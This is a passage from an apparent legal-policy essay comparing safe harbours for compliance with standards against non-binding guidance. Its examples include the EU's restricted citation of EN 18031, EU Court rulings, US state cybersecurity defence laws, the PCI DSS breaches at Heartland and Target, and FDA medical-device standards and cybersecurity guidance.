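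### EN 18031 and the optional password

The clearest recent example of restricted citation concerns the cybersecurity of radio equipment. In 2022 the EU activated three requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive. Internet-connected equipment must not harm networks, equipment that handles personal data (including toys, childcare devices and wearables) must protect privacy, and internet-connected equipment that handles money must help prevent fraud. CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard, EN 18031, with one part for each requirement.

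The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three parts in January 2025 but attached the following restrictions.

| Part of EN 18031 | Text affected | When the presumption is lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | Always | They explain and illustrate the requirements |
| All three | Clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, on passwords | If the user may choose not to set and use a password | A device without a password is open to anyone who can reach it |
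| Part 2 (privacy) | Clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6, on access control in toys and childcare equipment | If a parent or guardian does not have control over access | A product could meet the clauses without giving them that control |
| Part 3 (fraud) | Clause 6.3.2.4, the criteria for assessing secure updates | Always, for the fraud requirement | No single method that the clause accepts is enough to protect money |

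The password clauses cover the strength of both factory-set passwords and those chosen later, but a manufacturer could satisfy them and still let the owner skip the password. A home camera keeps the presumption of conformity if it won't work until its owner sets a password. If the owner can skip that step by pressing "not now", the camera loses the presumption and its manufacturer needs a notified body to assess it.

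The Commission went further on updates. CAICT, a Chinese research institute that summarised the decision for exporters, explains that clause 6.3.2.4 lists four categories of method, including digital signatures, secure communication and access control, and that none is sufficient alone for financial assets. Yet a manufacturer could have met the standard by using only one. The restriction applies whatever the manufacturer does, so even a payment terminal with excellent update security gets no presumption of conformity on this point and in practice has to go to a notified body.

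The first restriction in the table leaves a single document containing both a safe harbour and non-binding exemplars. The exemplars are the excluded material, which *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*, from the trade publication Think WIoT, describes as examples and additional explanations. Manufacturers can still learn from them, but can no longer use them to claim that a product complies.

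EN 18031 also bears on the claim by Schuett and colleagues that regulators find it easier to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. The Commission found real faults in a long technical text before the text gave any company legal protection. But the standard already had clauses on passwords, children's toys and updates, which the Commission judged too lenient. None of the four restrictions concerns a danger that the drafters had failed to consider, so the episode is good evidence that officials can catch weak clauses, but not that they can notice when a clause is missing.

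### What the EU Court decided

The Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal nature of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, an Irish builder had laid crushed stone bought from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The building cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture, and the builder spent more than €1.5 million on repairs. It sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract, relying on the Irish rule that goods must be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how a harmonised standard for such stone affected the claim.

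The Court held first that it had jurisdiction to interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law. Although a private body had written the standard and compliance was voluntary, the Commission had requested and supervised it, and its content determined which products enjoyed the presumption. The Court then read the presumption narrowly. The presumption exists to let goods move freely between member states, so it does not settle whether goods are merchantable or fit for purpose under national sales law, and the standard does not bind a national judge in a contract dispute. A supplier can therefore meet all its regulatory requirements and still be liable to its customer, and Hurwitz and Lu expect the same to happen to developers under the AI Act. A manufacturer that follows a voluntary standard can also be liable to injured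 people under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, because the Directive's defence for defects that result from obeying mandatory rules does not cover voluntary standards.

This second holding may be the more useful one for choosing a design. Private parties can still bring claims over risks that the standard omits or covers badly, so a manufacturer keeps some financial reason to look beyond the text. That reason is stronger when customers can trace the harm, which is easy with a cracked floor and much harder with leaked data.

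The other case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), concerned public access to the standards, which standards bodies sell under copyright. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org of the United States and Right to Know of Ireland, asked the Commission for four of them, three on toys and one on testing for the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. It did not decide whether the standards are protected by copyright.

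The Court's reasoning also clarifies that anyone challenging the presumption must show either that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is defective. Both arguments require a copy of the standard, so access matters directly for checkbox safety. A security researcher who has to buy a set of documents to find out what they omit will often not bother, and the manufacturers who already own them have little reason to publicise the gaps.

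Both judgments have made the system slower. Ashton writes that the Court worsened the delays by strengthening the standards' legal status, and that the free-access requirement complicates publication. After *James Elliott*, the Commission had to treat each citation as a legal act that it might have to defend in court, and since late 2018 it has cited standards by formal decision. This added delay comes from the legal protection itself. An exemplar needs less scrutiny before publication because no authority has to presume that those who follow it comply with the law.

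### Six years for a standard

The Commission says standards take an average of six years to develop, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). At that pace, a standard begun in December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, would be finished about now.

EN 18031 was much faster, probably because a legal deadline was approaching. The Commission requested the standard in August 2022, the standard came out in August 2024, and the citation followed in January 2025. Drafting took about 24 months, and the legal review, which attracts much of the complaint, took about five. The EU still had to postpone the new requirements by a year, from August 2024 to August 2025, and manufacturers had only six months between learning of the restrictions attached to the citation and having to comply.

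Backlogs form when a new law needs many standards at once. For the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected products, the Commission requested 41 standards in early 2025. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first appeared on 18 November 2026. Most of the Act's obligations take effect in December 2027. The standards for the EU's AI Act are also late.

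These figures measure how long it takes to produce a standard, which differs somewhat from how long it takes to update one. A revision can be quicker than a new text, but the old version often keeps its presumption of conformity for a year or more after the new one is cited, to give manufacturers time to change their products. The Commission can, however, end the presumption without waiting for a replacement. If a clause turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can restrict it, and manufacturers must then prove in some other way that they meet the essential requirement. A legislature could easily copy this feature in a safe harbour for AI, but it would still need someone to report the problem and an authority willing to disrupt firms that had relied on the text in good faith.

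### Common specifications and the 2026 reforms

When the standards bodies do not deliver a standard, the Commission can in some sectors write the technical requirements itself. These common specifications give manufacturers another way to demonstrate compliance. Ashton traces the idea to a 2016 directive on the accessibility of public websites and notes that legislators have used it increasingly since. Common specifications should shorten the wait for technical requirements, but they also remove a check. The Commission found fault with the clauses that CEN and CENELEC wrote for EN 18031, but it would have been reviewing its own work if it had written them.

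Industry groups mostly oppose wider use of the power, because they want industry to keep control of standard-setting and because they find the drafting process unclear. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), adds that the copyright question is unresolved and that extending the power before the wider reform could fragment the rules. On 9 June 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to extend the power to more product laws, with several limits. The Commission may act without first asking the standards bodies only "as a measure of last resort", and must then report on the alternatives that failed. The power lapses after 48 months. In late November the Parliament voted on the package containing these rules.

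The Commission proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 on 6 October 2026. It wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, more use of technical specifications from outside the three European standardisation bodies, and free access to harmonised standards through dedicated repositories. It expects the changes to cut the average development time from six years to four. The most interesting idea for fast-moving risks would allow interim deliverables, issued while committees are still working on the full standard, to support a claim of conformity. Protection would begin earlier but rest on a less finished text, which is a sensible trade only if the Commission is quick to correct the texts it has protected.

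Consumer and business groups disagree about who should check harmonised standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility and to replace its consultants with a permanent team of legal and technical experts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, wants binding timelines of 9 to 12 months for standardisation requests and shorter voting periods. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December by Small Business Standards and two allied organisations, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of smaller firms. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so Regulation 1025/2012 remains in force.

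The general product framework is further behind. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission planned to propose revisions to the 2008 rules and to market surveillance in the third quarter of the year. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was preparing a draft that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. Decision 768/2008 remains the template until legislators replace it. The Commission's evaluation, published in 2022, identified a weakness that faster drafting would not fix. The rules concentrate on when a manufacturer first places a product on the market, but compliance may need checking again later, for example after a repair. The evaluation was concerned with recycled and repaired goods, but the same difficulty arises with any product whose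 software the manufacturer keeps changing after the sale.

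## Cybersecurity: protected frameworks and unprotected examples

A company's computer network is even harder to certify permanently than a product that receives software updates, because staff leave, machines miss patches, and attackers look for gaps in the existing defences. Several US states nevertheless give legal protection to companies that base their security on a published framework, and the payment-card industry has had firms assessed against its own standard for about two decades. Government agencies in the US and the EU also publish examples of good security, but these give firms no legal protection.

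### Ohio's Data Protection Act

Ohio's 2018 Act was the first of the state laws. The affirmative defence it gives firms after a data breach depends on a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Under Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, most businesses can choose from, or combine, six sources:

- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework;
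- NIST's Special Publication 800-171;
- NIST's Special Publications 800-53 and 800-53A;
- FedRAMP, the federal scheme for assessing cloud services;
- the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit;
- the international ISO/IEC 27000 series.

A firm already subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for hospitals and banks, can qualify by conforming to those rules in full. The payment-card standard counts only if the firm also conforms to one of the six frameworks.

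The Act's definition of reasonable conformity is circular, because a programme qualifies if it "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the list. The Ohio State Bar Association points out that the Act does not explain how a company can prove this, and ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that NIST's standards have no standard certification process. The Act lets the scale of the programme depend on the firm's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. But a court still has to decide after the breach whether the programme conformed closely enough, which leaves firms with the kind of uncertainty that safe harbours are supposed to remove.

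The defence applies to tort claims, brought under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, that a failure to take reasonable security measures caused a data breach. It does not cover a customer's claim for breach of contract or a regulator's penalty. For the claims it covers, it is broader than the EU's presumption of conformity, because it defeats the whole claim even if the attacker exploited a weakness the framework does not address.

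Ohio did include a form of residual duty by requiring that the programme be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards" to the data. Suppose an Ohio clinic follows a listed framework and makes staff approve each login on their phones. Attackers who have stolen a password can send repeated requests until a tired employee approves one. If security researchers had been warning of this trick for months and the clinic had done nothing, a patient could argue that the clinic had anticipated the threat, or should have, and had not designed its programme to meet it. The argument seems sound in theory, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

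When a listed framework changes, an Ohio firm has a year from the publication date to conform. NIST published version 1.1 of its framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024, so a firm relying on it had until February 2025 to conform to the new version. If a danger became known just after the 2018 version and only a revision could deal with it, the firm could have kept its defence for almost seven years without responding. That is the worst case, because the framework consists mostly of broad outcomes, and a new attack usually falls under one of them.

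Ohio's deadline can also be too short. The payment-card industry published version 4.0 of its standard in March 2022 and let merchants use the previous version until March 2024. A merchant that relied on the standard for its Ohio defence had to switch by March 2023, a year before the card industry required it.

### How other states changed the bargain

Later laws kept roughly the same list of frameworks as Ohio's but changed what a firm gets for following one. Utah Code's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) is closest to Ohio's. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) offers firms much less, and Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) protects only firms with fewer than 250 employees.

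| State | Protection | Conduct that forfeits it | Time to catch up with a revised framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Defence to tort claims over a breach | None listed separately | One year |
| Utah | Defence to claims over a breach, the response to it or notification of victims | Ignoring a known threat that then causes the breach | One year |
| Connecticut | No punitive damages | Gross negligence, or wilful or wanton conduct | Six months |
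| Texas | No exemplary (punitive) damages | None listed separately | One year, or until the framework's own implementation date if later |

Utah deals with the clinic's problem most directly. A firm loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, did not take known remedies within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of that threat. This is close to a legal definition of checkbox safety, and it works without anyone having to revise the framework. However, a risk assessment meant to improve security does not count as actual notice, though it would often be the most important source of it. The exemption is sensible because a firm that could lose its protection by writing down a weakness might stop looking for weaknesses. But it also means that if the clinic's own assessment identified the login trick and the managers did nothing about it, the clinic could keep its defence.

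Utah also sensibly ties one deadline to urgency. A firm that relies on compliance with government regulations must adapt to an amendment within a reasonable time, which depends partly on how urgent the risk is. For revised frameworks, Utah sets a fixed deadline of one year, as Ohio does.

Connecticut's safe harbour gives firms very little protection. It spares them punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, but not if they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully or wantonly. Courts seldom award punitive damages for anything milder, so firms lose the protection in nearly every case where they would need it. They also remain liable for ordinary compensation, so a Connecticut clinic still has a financial reason to fix the login problem.

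Texas bases its requirements on firm size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need measures such as password policies and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 need measures including the most basic tier of the CIS controls, and those with 100 to 249 must follow a full framework. The drafting is untidy, because another clause requires programmes of any size to conform to a recognised framework. *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, concludes that the law is too limited and unclear to make much difference to how firms in the state weigh their risks.

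Other states set different conditions, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). Iowa requires a firm to spend at least as much on its security programme as its maximum probable loss from a breach, which is far more than reasonable care would demand. If a breach would cost $5 million and has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, even perfect security is worth only $500,000 that year, but Iowa would require the firm to spend $5 million. Tennessee limits liability in class actions to gross negligence and wilful and wanton misconduct, whether or not the firm follows a framework. Quinn Emanuel considers that law probably the most protective in the country, although it gives firms no reason to adopt a framework.

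The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued in his veto letter that protecting firms that substantially comply with standards would encourage them to do the minimum. This is the main argument critics make against safe harbours.

### Smaller fines for health-care providers

The U.S. federal government offers a milder reward. *Public Law 116-321* (2021) requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the security rules for patient data, to consider whether an organisation has had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If so, HHS can reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement. The organisation chooses the practices, which can come from NIST or from a set that government and industry developed for health care.

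Congress also barred HHS from treating an organisation's lack of these practices as a reason to raise fines or extend audits. The guidance can therefore only help a firm in its dealings with HHS, whereas ignoring official guidance can ordinarily be cited as evidence of carelessness.

HHS took time to put the law into effect. In April 2022 it was still asking organisations how they were implementing the practices, and that year GAO, the federal audit office, reported that HHS was still setting up a process to review them.

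HHS's *Providence Medical Institute Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024) shows how the reward can be based on security practices from well after a breach. On three consecutive Sundays in February and March 2018, ransomware hit an orthopaedic practice that Providence had bought, encrypting the records of 85,000 people. The practice used obsolete operating systems, its staff shared administrator logins, and nobody changed the compromised passwords after the first two attacks. HHS set the penalty at $300,000, then took off 20% ($60,000) because Providence had shown in October 2021 that it had recognised practices in place for the previous 12 months.

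Those 12 months began more than two years after the attacks. Congress required HHS to look at "the previous 12 months" without specifying what they must precede, so a provider can adopt the practices after a breach and still earn the discount. Patients benefit from the later improvement, but the law gives providers little reason to improve security before a breach. It could not have given Providence a reason to do so, since the attacks came before the law. A discount of only $60,000, which a firm may never need, is also unlikely to persuade a chain of 35 medical offices to rebuild its security.

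HHS does check the evidence. In a 2024 notice to Children's Hospital Colorado, it proposed a penalty of $548,265 and refused any reduction because the hospital had not shown that it had the practices in place for 12 months. A 20% cut would have saved the hospital about $110,000. One of the hospital's breaches, in 2020, was a real example of the clinic's problem. Two employees approved login requests they had not made, and intruders got into their email accounts despite the hospital's two-step authentication.

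### Whether the state laws changed anything

No reported decision appears to have applied any of the state defences to a data breach, eight years after Ohio passed the first. Quinn Emanuel's comparison cites none. Courts may have had few opportunities. *2025 Ohio 2604* (2025) was an appeal in a breach suit against a state agency. The trial court had called identity theft after data breaches a "novel issue for Ohio state courts" and had dismissed the case because the plaintiff lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury to sue over. Defendants also have good reasons to avoid the defence. It raises questions of fact about a firm's actual security, so a company would usually have to open its records to the other side before it could win, and many would prefer to settle.

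Ohio's legislature expected the Act to discourage some lawsuits and to let courts dispose of others sooner. It may have discouraged some, because a lawyer who learns that a company has a well-documented programme may turn down the case. There is no evidence either way, since such cases leave no record.

Evidence on adoption is no better. A firm does not have to register its programme or tell anyone that it intends to rely on the defence, so nobody can count the firms that improved their security because of the law. Supporters rely instead on the incentive being plausible. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) favours safe harbours as a way to reform security in health care. Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* reports that Tony Sager, a senior executive at CIS, called Ohio's approach "a promising model". Sager knows the field well, but CIS has an interest in the Ohio law, which gives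 firms a legal reason to use the controls it publishes.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of the safe harbours on breaches. Reported breaches across the United States rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, according to figures that Quinn Emanuel cites, but most states had no safe harbour law, so the rise is not evidence for or against them. The effect would be difficult to measure. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* analysed a different kind of law, which requires firms to tell people when their data leaks. All 50 states and the District of Columbia adopted such laws between 2003 and 2018, which gave researchers far more to compare than a handful of safe harbours would, yet the paper found no systematic evidence that the notification laws reduced breaches. A similar study of safe harbours could easily miss a modest effect.

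### Certified and breached: the payment-card standard

The payment-card industry has a much longer record of what happens when firms pass an assessment and then suffer an attack. The big card companies published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004 and impose it by contract on those who handle card data. Large merchants and processors must have an annual assessment, normally by an outside assessor whom they hire and pay. Visa added a safe harbour that exempted a bank from Visa's fines for a breach at one of its merchants if the merchant had been fully compliant at the time, though an assessor's certificate was not enough to qualify.

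Heartland Payment Systems, a New Jersey company that processed about 100 million card transactions a month, passed its assessment in April 2008. Attackers had been inside its corporate network since late 2007. They got in through SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a flawed web form, which runs them. According to a 2010 paper by Julia Cheney of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the faulty code was about eight years old, and neither internal nor external audits had found it. In May 2008, the attackers crossed into the separate payment network and installed software to copy card numbers as they passed through. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Prosecutors later said more than 130 million card numbers were stolen from Heartland and several other companies.

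The assessors therefore missed both the flaw and the intruders. The standard also had a gap, because it required firms to encrypt card data sent over open, public networks but not data moving within their own networks, where the thieves intercepted it. Heartland's management responded by developing encryption that would protect card numbers from the shop's terminal onwards. Version 4.0 of the standard, published 14 years after the theft, still limits its rule on encrypting data in transit to open, public networks.

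Target, the American retailer, obtained its certification in September 2013. In November, attackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter its network and installed software on its cash registers that copied card details from the machines' memory. They took about 40 million card numbers. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that Target had apparently failed to respond to several automatic warnings during the attack and had not properly isolated its most sensitive systems. Ignoring the warnings violated the standard, which required firms to monitor for intrusions and respond to alerts, but the standard only recommended isolating the card systems from the rest of the network.

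The card industry replied that neither certificate proved compliance on the day of the attack. In March 2009 Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, less than a year after the company had passed its audit. A senior Visa executive argued that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, blamed the assessors and called their audits worthless.

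Visa's reply is partly convincing. Verizon, which both assesses firms and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that only about 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. It also reported that none of the breached companies it had investigated in ten years had been fully compliant. If compliance made no difference to the chance of a breach, about 29% of the victims should have been compliant, and the chance of finding ten non-compliant victims in a row would be 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%. So the pattern is unlikely to be luck, and compliance may really protect firms. But investigators also search a breached network far more thoroughly than an annual assessor does, and in a large company they will nearly always find some small lapse. If any such lapse means the firm was not compliant, the standard itself will almost never appear to have failed.

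Washington State took the opposite approach in a 2010 law that can make businesses reimburse banks for replacing stolen cards. A business is exempt if an annual assessment found it compliant within the year before the breach, and that assessment cannot be revoked afterwards to remove the exemption. Heartland and Target would both have met this condition, so a rule like Washington's would have protected them from such claims.

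Legislators thus face a difficult choice between protecting firms that actually complied and protecting firms that passed an assessment. Visa's safe harbour does the first, but almost no breached firm can show that it was compliant, so the protection is worth little and will persuade few laggards to improve. Washington's is more valuable to firms, but a firm keeps it while its defences deteriorate, and can keep it even if the assessor was careless. Ohio's is closer to Visa's, since the firm must prove that it maintained and complied with its programme, though the word "reasonably" gives the firm some leeway. A legislature that protected AI developers on the basis of an outside audit would have to make the same choice, because a developer can change a model soon after the audit.

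### Examples that protect nobody

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 separates what a firm should achieve from suggestions for achieving it. The core text lists 106 outcomes under six headings, from governance to recovery. One is that a firm authenticates its users, services and hardware. For each outcome, NIST publishes "implementation examples" in a separate online table. Those for authentication include requiring more than one proof of identity and enforcing a minimum strength for passwords. NIST presents the examples as illustrations, not as a complete list of possible actions or a minimum that a firm must meet.

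NIST keeps the examples apart from the core so that it can revise them more often. Almost six years passed between the last two versions of the framework, and each revision involves drafts, workshops and public comment. NIST can add an example to the online table, such as one about employees who approve false login requests, without any of those steps. The addition would almost certainly not count as a final revision of the framework, so it would not start the one-year deadline in Ohio's law. NIST can therefore publish a warning quickly without changing any firm's legal position, but an Ohio firm could keep its defence without reading it.

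The core's broad wording also covers gaps that the payment-card standard left. It includes protecting data in transit, with no exception for a company's own network, and version 2.0 adds an explicit outcome for data in use. One example under that outcome is to remove confidential data from memory, where Target's attackers found the card numbers, as soon as a system no longer needs it. But this example appeared ten years after the Target breach. The framework may describe a risk better than a detailed standard does and still be late, and keeping examples in a separate table helps only if the agency keeps using the table.

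The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has produced a different kind of example. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires organisations in important sectors to manage their security risks. In October 2024 the Commission adopted detailed binding requirements for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses, and in June 2025 ENISA published non-binding guidance on how to meet them. For each requirement, the guidance gives advice and examples of evidence that a firm could show a supervisor, such as a written policy, a log or a test record. The process took about eight months, compared with 24 months to draft the radio-equipment standard EN 18031, although ENISA only had to explain existing requirements.

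A firm that copies ENISA's examples is not presumed to have complied, and the authorities can fine the most important organisations up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Where the binding rules apply a requirement only "as appropriate", a firm may decide that the requirement is not appropriate for it, but must document its reasons. This is useful because the firm has to think about the requirement and inspectors have a record they can challenge.

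Examples of evidence are probably more prone to box-ticking than examples of action. A firm that follows NIST's suggestion about passwords has at least improved its passwords, whereas one that follows ENISA's suggestion to keep a record may have improved only its records. A hurried supervisor may also ask only for the documents in the guidance. This is a mild form of Black's compliance paradox. Many member states were late in passing NIS2 into national law, so there is little enforcement from which to judge how supervisors use the guidance. There is also no good evidence that NIST's examples have reduced breaches, but they do leave the regulator or an injured customer free to argue that following them was not enough.

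### One framework, several legal effects

Legislatures can give a voluntary framework legal effects that its drafters do not control. NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance, but Ohio made following it a defence, Connecticut made it a bar on punitive damages, and Congress made it a ground for smaller fines. The Texas AI law treats NIST's guidance on AI risks in a similar way. Utah left the Cybersecurity Framework off its list of recognised frameworks, though Quinn Emanuel describes the state's frameworks as the same as Ohio's. A Utah firm that uses it can still qualify for protection, but has to show that its programme meets the state's own description of reasonable security. Ohio, Connecticut, Utah and Texas all use the old form of safe harbour, a fixed list, but only Texas added "other similar frameworks" so that a new one could count without an amendment.

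Elsewhere, firms have only the general law. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) describe how states have filled the gap left by Congress, some by requiring "reasonable" cybersecurity and others by offering safe harbours. The two approaches can treat the same document very differently. In 2016 California's attorney general described the CIS controls as a minimum level of security, and took the view that failing to implement all those relevant to an organisation amounts to a lack of reasonable security.

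A retailer with 300 employees that follows the CIS controls and then loses its customers' data would face different liability in different states. In Ohio it would have a defence to the customers' tort claims. In Connecticut it would still owe ordinary compensation. In Texas it would be too large for the safe harbour. In California it would have met what the attorney general regarded as the minimum, but customers could still argue that its security was unreasonable. A company with customers across the country therefore cannot count on Ohio's protection, and has more reason than a local firm to address threats its framework omits.

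## Medical devices: recognised standards and non-binding guidance

Attackers who get into a hospital's network may also reach the infusion pumps and patient monitors connected to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices and can keep a new one off the market until its maker has satisfied the agency. The state cybersecurity laws, by contrast, do not require anyone to examine a firm's security until after a breach. The FDA also uses both designs. It gives manufacturers a limited legal benefit for meeting certain technical standards, and it publishes guidance that is not binding under the agency's own rules.

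FDA examines riskier devices more closely. Most devices that need a review go through section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. FDA then "clears" the device. The riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is itself safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

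### Declarations of conformity

Congress added the safe harbour in 1997. Under section 514(c) of the Act (U.S. Code, *Performance standards*), FDA recognises standards written by outside bodies, and a manufacturer can declare that its device conforms to one instead of sending the evidence. For example, the maker of an infusion pump may have to show that the pump won't give patients an electric shock. If a recognised standard sets out a test for leaking current and a maximum reading, the maker can run the test and sign a declaration, normally without sending any data. FDA must accept the declaration unless the supporting data do not show conformity or the standard does not apply to that pump. The maker can also ignore the standard and prove electrical safety in another way.

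FDA has to accept only that a pump meets a recognised standard. In *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), FDA explains that conformity generally satisfies only part of a submission, because a device may raise questions that no recognised standard addresses. If the pump has a new wireless link, the maker must still show that the link is safe. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act limits its presumption of conformity in much the same way, but FDA's reviewer applies the limit before the device goes on sale and with the whole submission available.

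Declaring conformity also exposes the manufacturer to a penalty. If the device fails to meet the standard in any respect, the law treats it as adulterated and it is illegal to sell. Falsifying a declaration is a separate offence. A manufacturer that has adapted the test to suit its product can still cite the standard, but it must send its data instead of a declaration.

FDA relies on declarations most where a standard contains both a test and a pass mark. Where the standard leaves the pass mark or the choice of test to the manufacturer, the agency wants an explanation and a summary of the results. It cites ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices, as too general for a declaration alone. A company can follow every step of such a standard and still judge its risks badly. Much of the standards work on AI concerns this kind of risk management, so a regulator that followed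 FDA's reasoning would give little credit for a declaration without supporting evidence.

### Partial recognition and withdrawal

Anyone can ask FDA to recognise a standard, and the agency must decide within 60 days and publish its reasons. It can recognise all or part of a standard. In *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), FDA says it will list the clauses it leaves out and explain why, much as the European Commission did for the password clauses of EN 18031. FDA will generally reject a standard that is scientifically unsound or conflicts with its policies, and it may reject one that impedes technical progress. Manufacturers can rely on a decision as soon as it appears in FDA's online database, without waiting for the formal notice in the Federal Register, whereas in the EU protection starts only with the formal notice.

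When a standards body issues a new edition, FDA usually sets a transition period in which it accepts declarations of conformity to either version. It can shorten the period, or allow none, if the change bears on an urgent public health problem. It can also withdraw recognition from a standard that is "no longer appropriate" without waiting for a replacement. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Two New Guidance Documents on Voluntary Consensus Standards* pointed out that the 2018 draft of this policy gave no criteria for that judgement, and the final version added none. Under the statute, a company that requests recognition of a standard is entitled to an answer within 60 days, but a researcher who finds a dangerous clause in a recognised standard has no equivalent right.

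When FDA withdraws its recognition of a standard, the change affects only later submissions. A pump that FDA cleared in 2019 based on a declaration of conformity to that standard can still be sold legally, and another company can still use it as a predicate for a new pump. That company cannot declare conformity to the withdrawn standard, so the old test drops out of use for new products, but the 2019 pumps may remain in hospitals for years.

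### Guidance that binds nobody

Section 10.115 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Good guidance practices* (2019), defines FDA guidance as documents that describe the agency's interpretation of or policy on a regulatory issue. They bind neither the public nor FDA. A manufacturer may use any other approach that satisfies the law, and the agency may not use "must" or "shall" in guidance except when describing an existing legal duty. If an official treats guidance as binding, the manufacturer can complain to that official's supervisor.

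The same section makes guidance a little stronger than this suggests, because FDA employees may depart from it only with an appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. Suppose one pump maker follows the guidance on encryption exactly and a second uses a better method that the guidance does not mention. A reviewer who wants more from the first has to justify the request internally, while the second has to persuade the reviewer that its method is good enough. The first maker therefore gets some of the assurance of a safe harbour, although it has no right to it. Black's compliance paradox applies strongly here, because a delayed launch can cost a manufacturer more than the extra security would earn it.

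FDA can revise guidance quickly. For a significant change, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final version, but it can skip the comment stage where prior comment is "not feasible or appropriate". For a minor (Level 2) change, it publishes the new text immediately and takes comments afterwards.

### Device cybersecurity from 2014 to 2026

FDA issued its first final guidance on security in premarket submissions, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, in October 2014. The seven-page document suggests functions such as ending idle sessions automatically, accepting only authenticated software updates and avoiding passwords that are the same on every unit. FDA also asks manufacturers to list all the risks they considered and provide a table linking each risk to a safeguard. This is a better defence against checkbox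 safety than a list of safeguards alone, because the company has to work out the risks itself. FDA would not typically need to review software changes made solely to strengthen security, so companies generally could not use the wait for clearance as a reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

In December 2016 FDA added guidance on flaws that come to light after sale. Manufacturers ordinarily have to report certain corrections to the agency. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FDA's Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2017), FDA said it did not intend to enforce this duty, even for a flaw that posed an unacceptable risk to patients, if four conditions held:

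- the flaw had caused no serious adverse effects;
- the manufacturer gave customers interim protection within 30 days;
- it fixed the flaw within 60 days;
- it belonged to an organisation through which companies share information about threats.

This amounts to a small safe harbour inside a non-binding document. It is legally weak because guidance does not bind FDA, but it is unusually well designed for fast-moving risks because a company earns the protection by responding quickly to a newly discovered flaw, whether or not any document had described it.

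FDA was much slower to revise the 2014 document. The first draft replacement, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2018), asked manufacturers to list the hardware and software components in each device. Such a list matters because a flaw in one widely used component can affect many manufacturers' products. In 2019 researchers disclosed URGENT/11, a set of flaws in networking software that many devices contained, and hospitals often could not tell which of their machines contained that software. FDA never finalised the 2018 draft. It published another in April 2022 and the final version, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), in September 2023.

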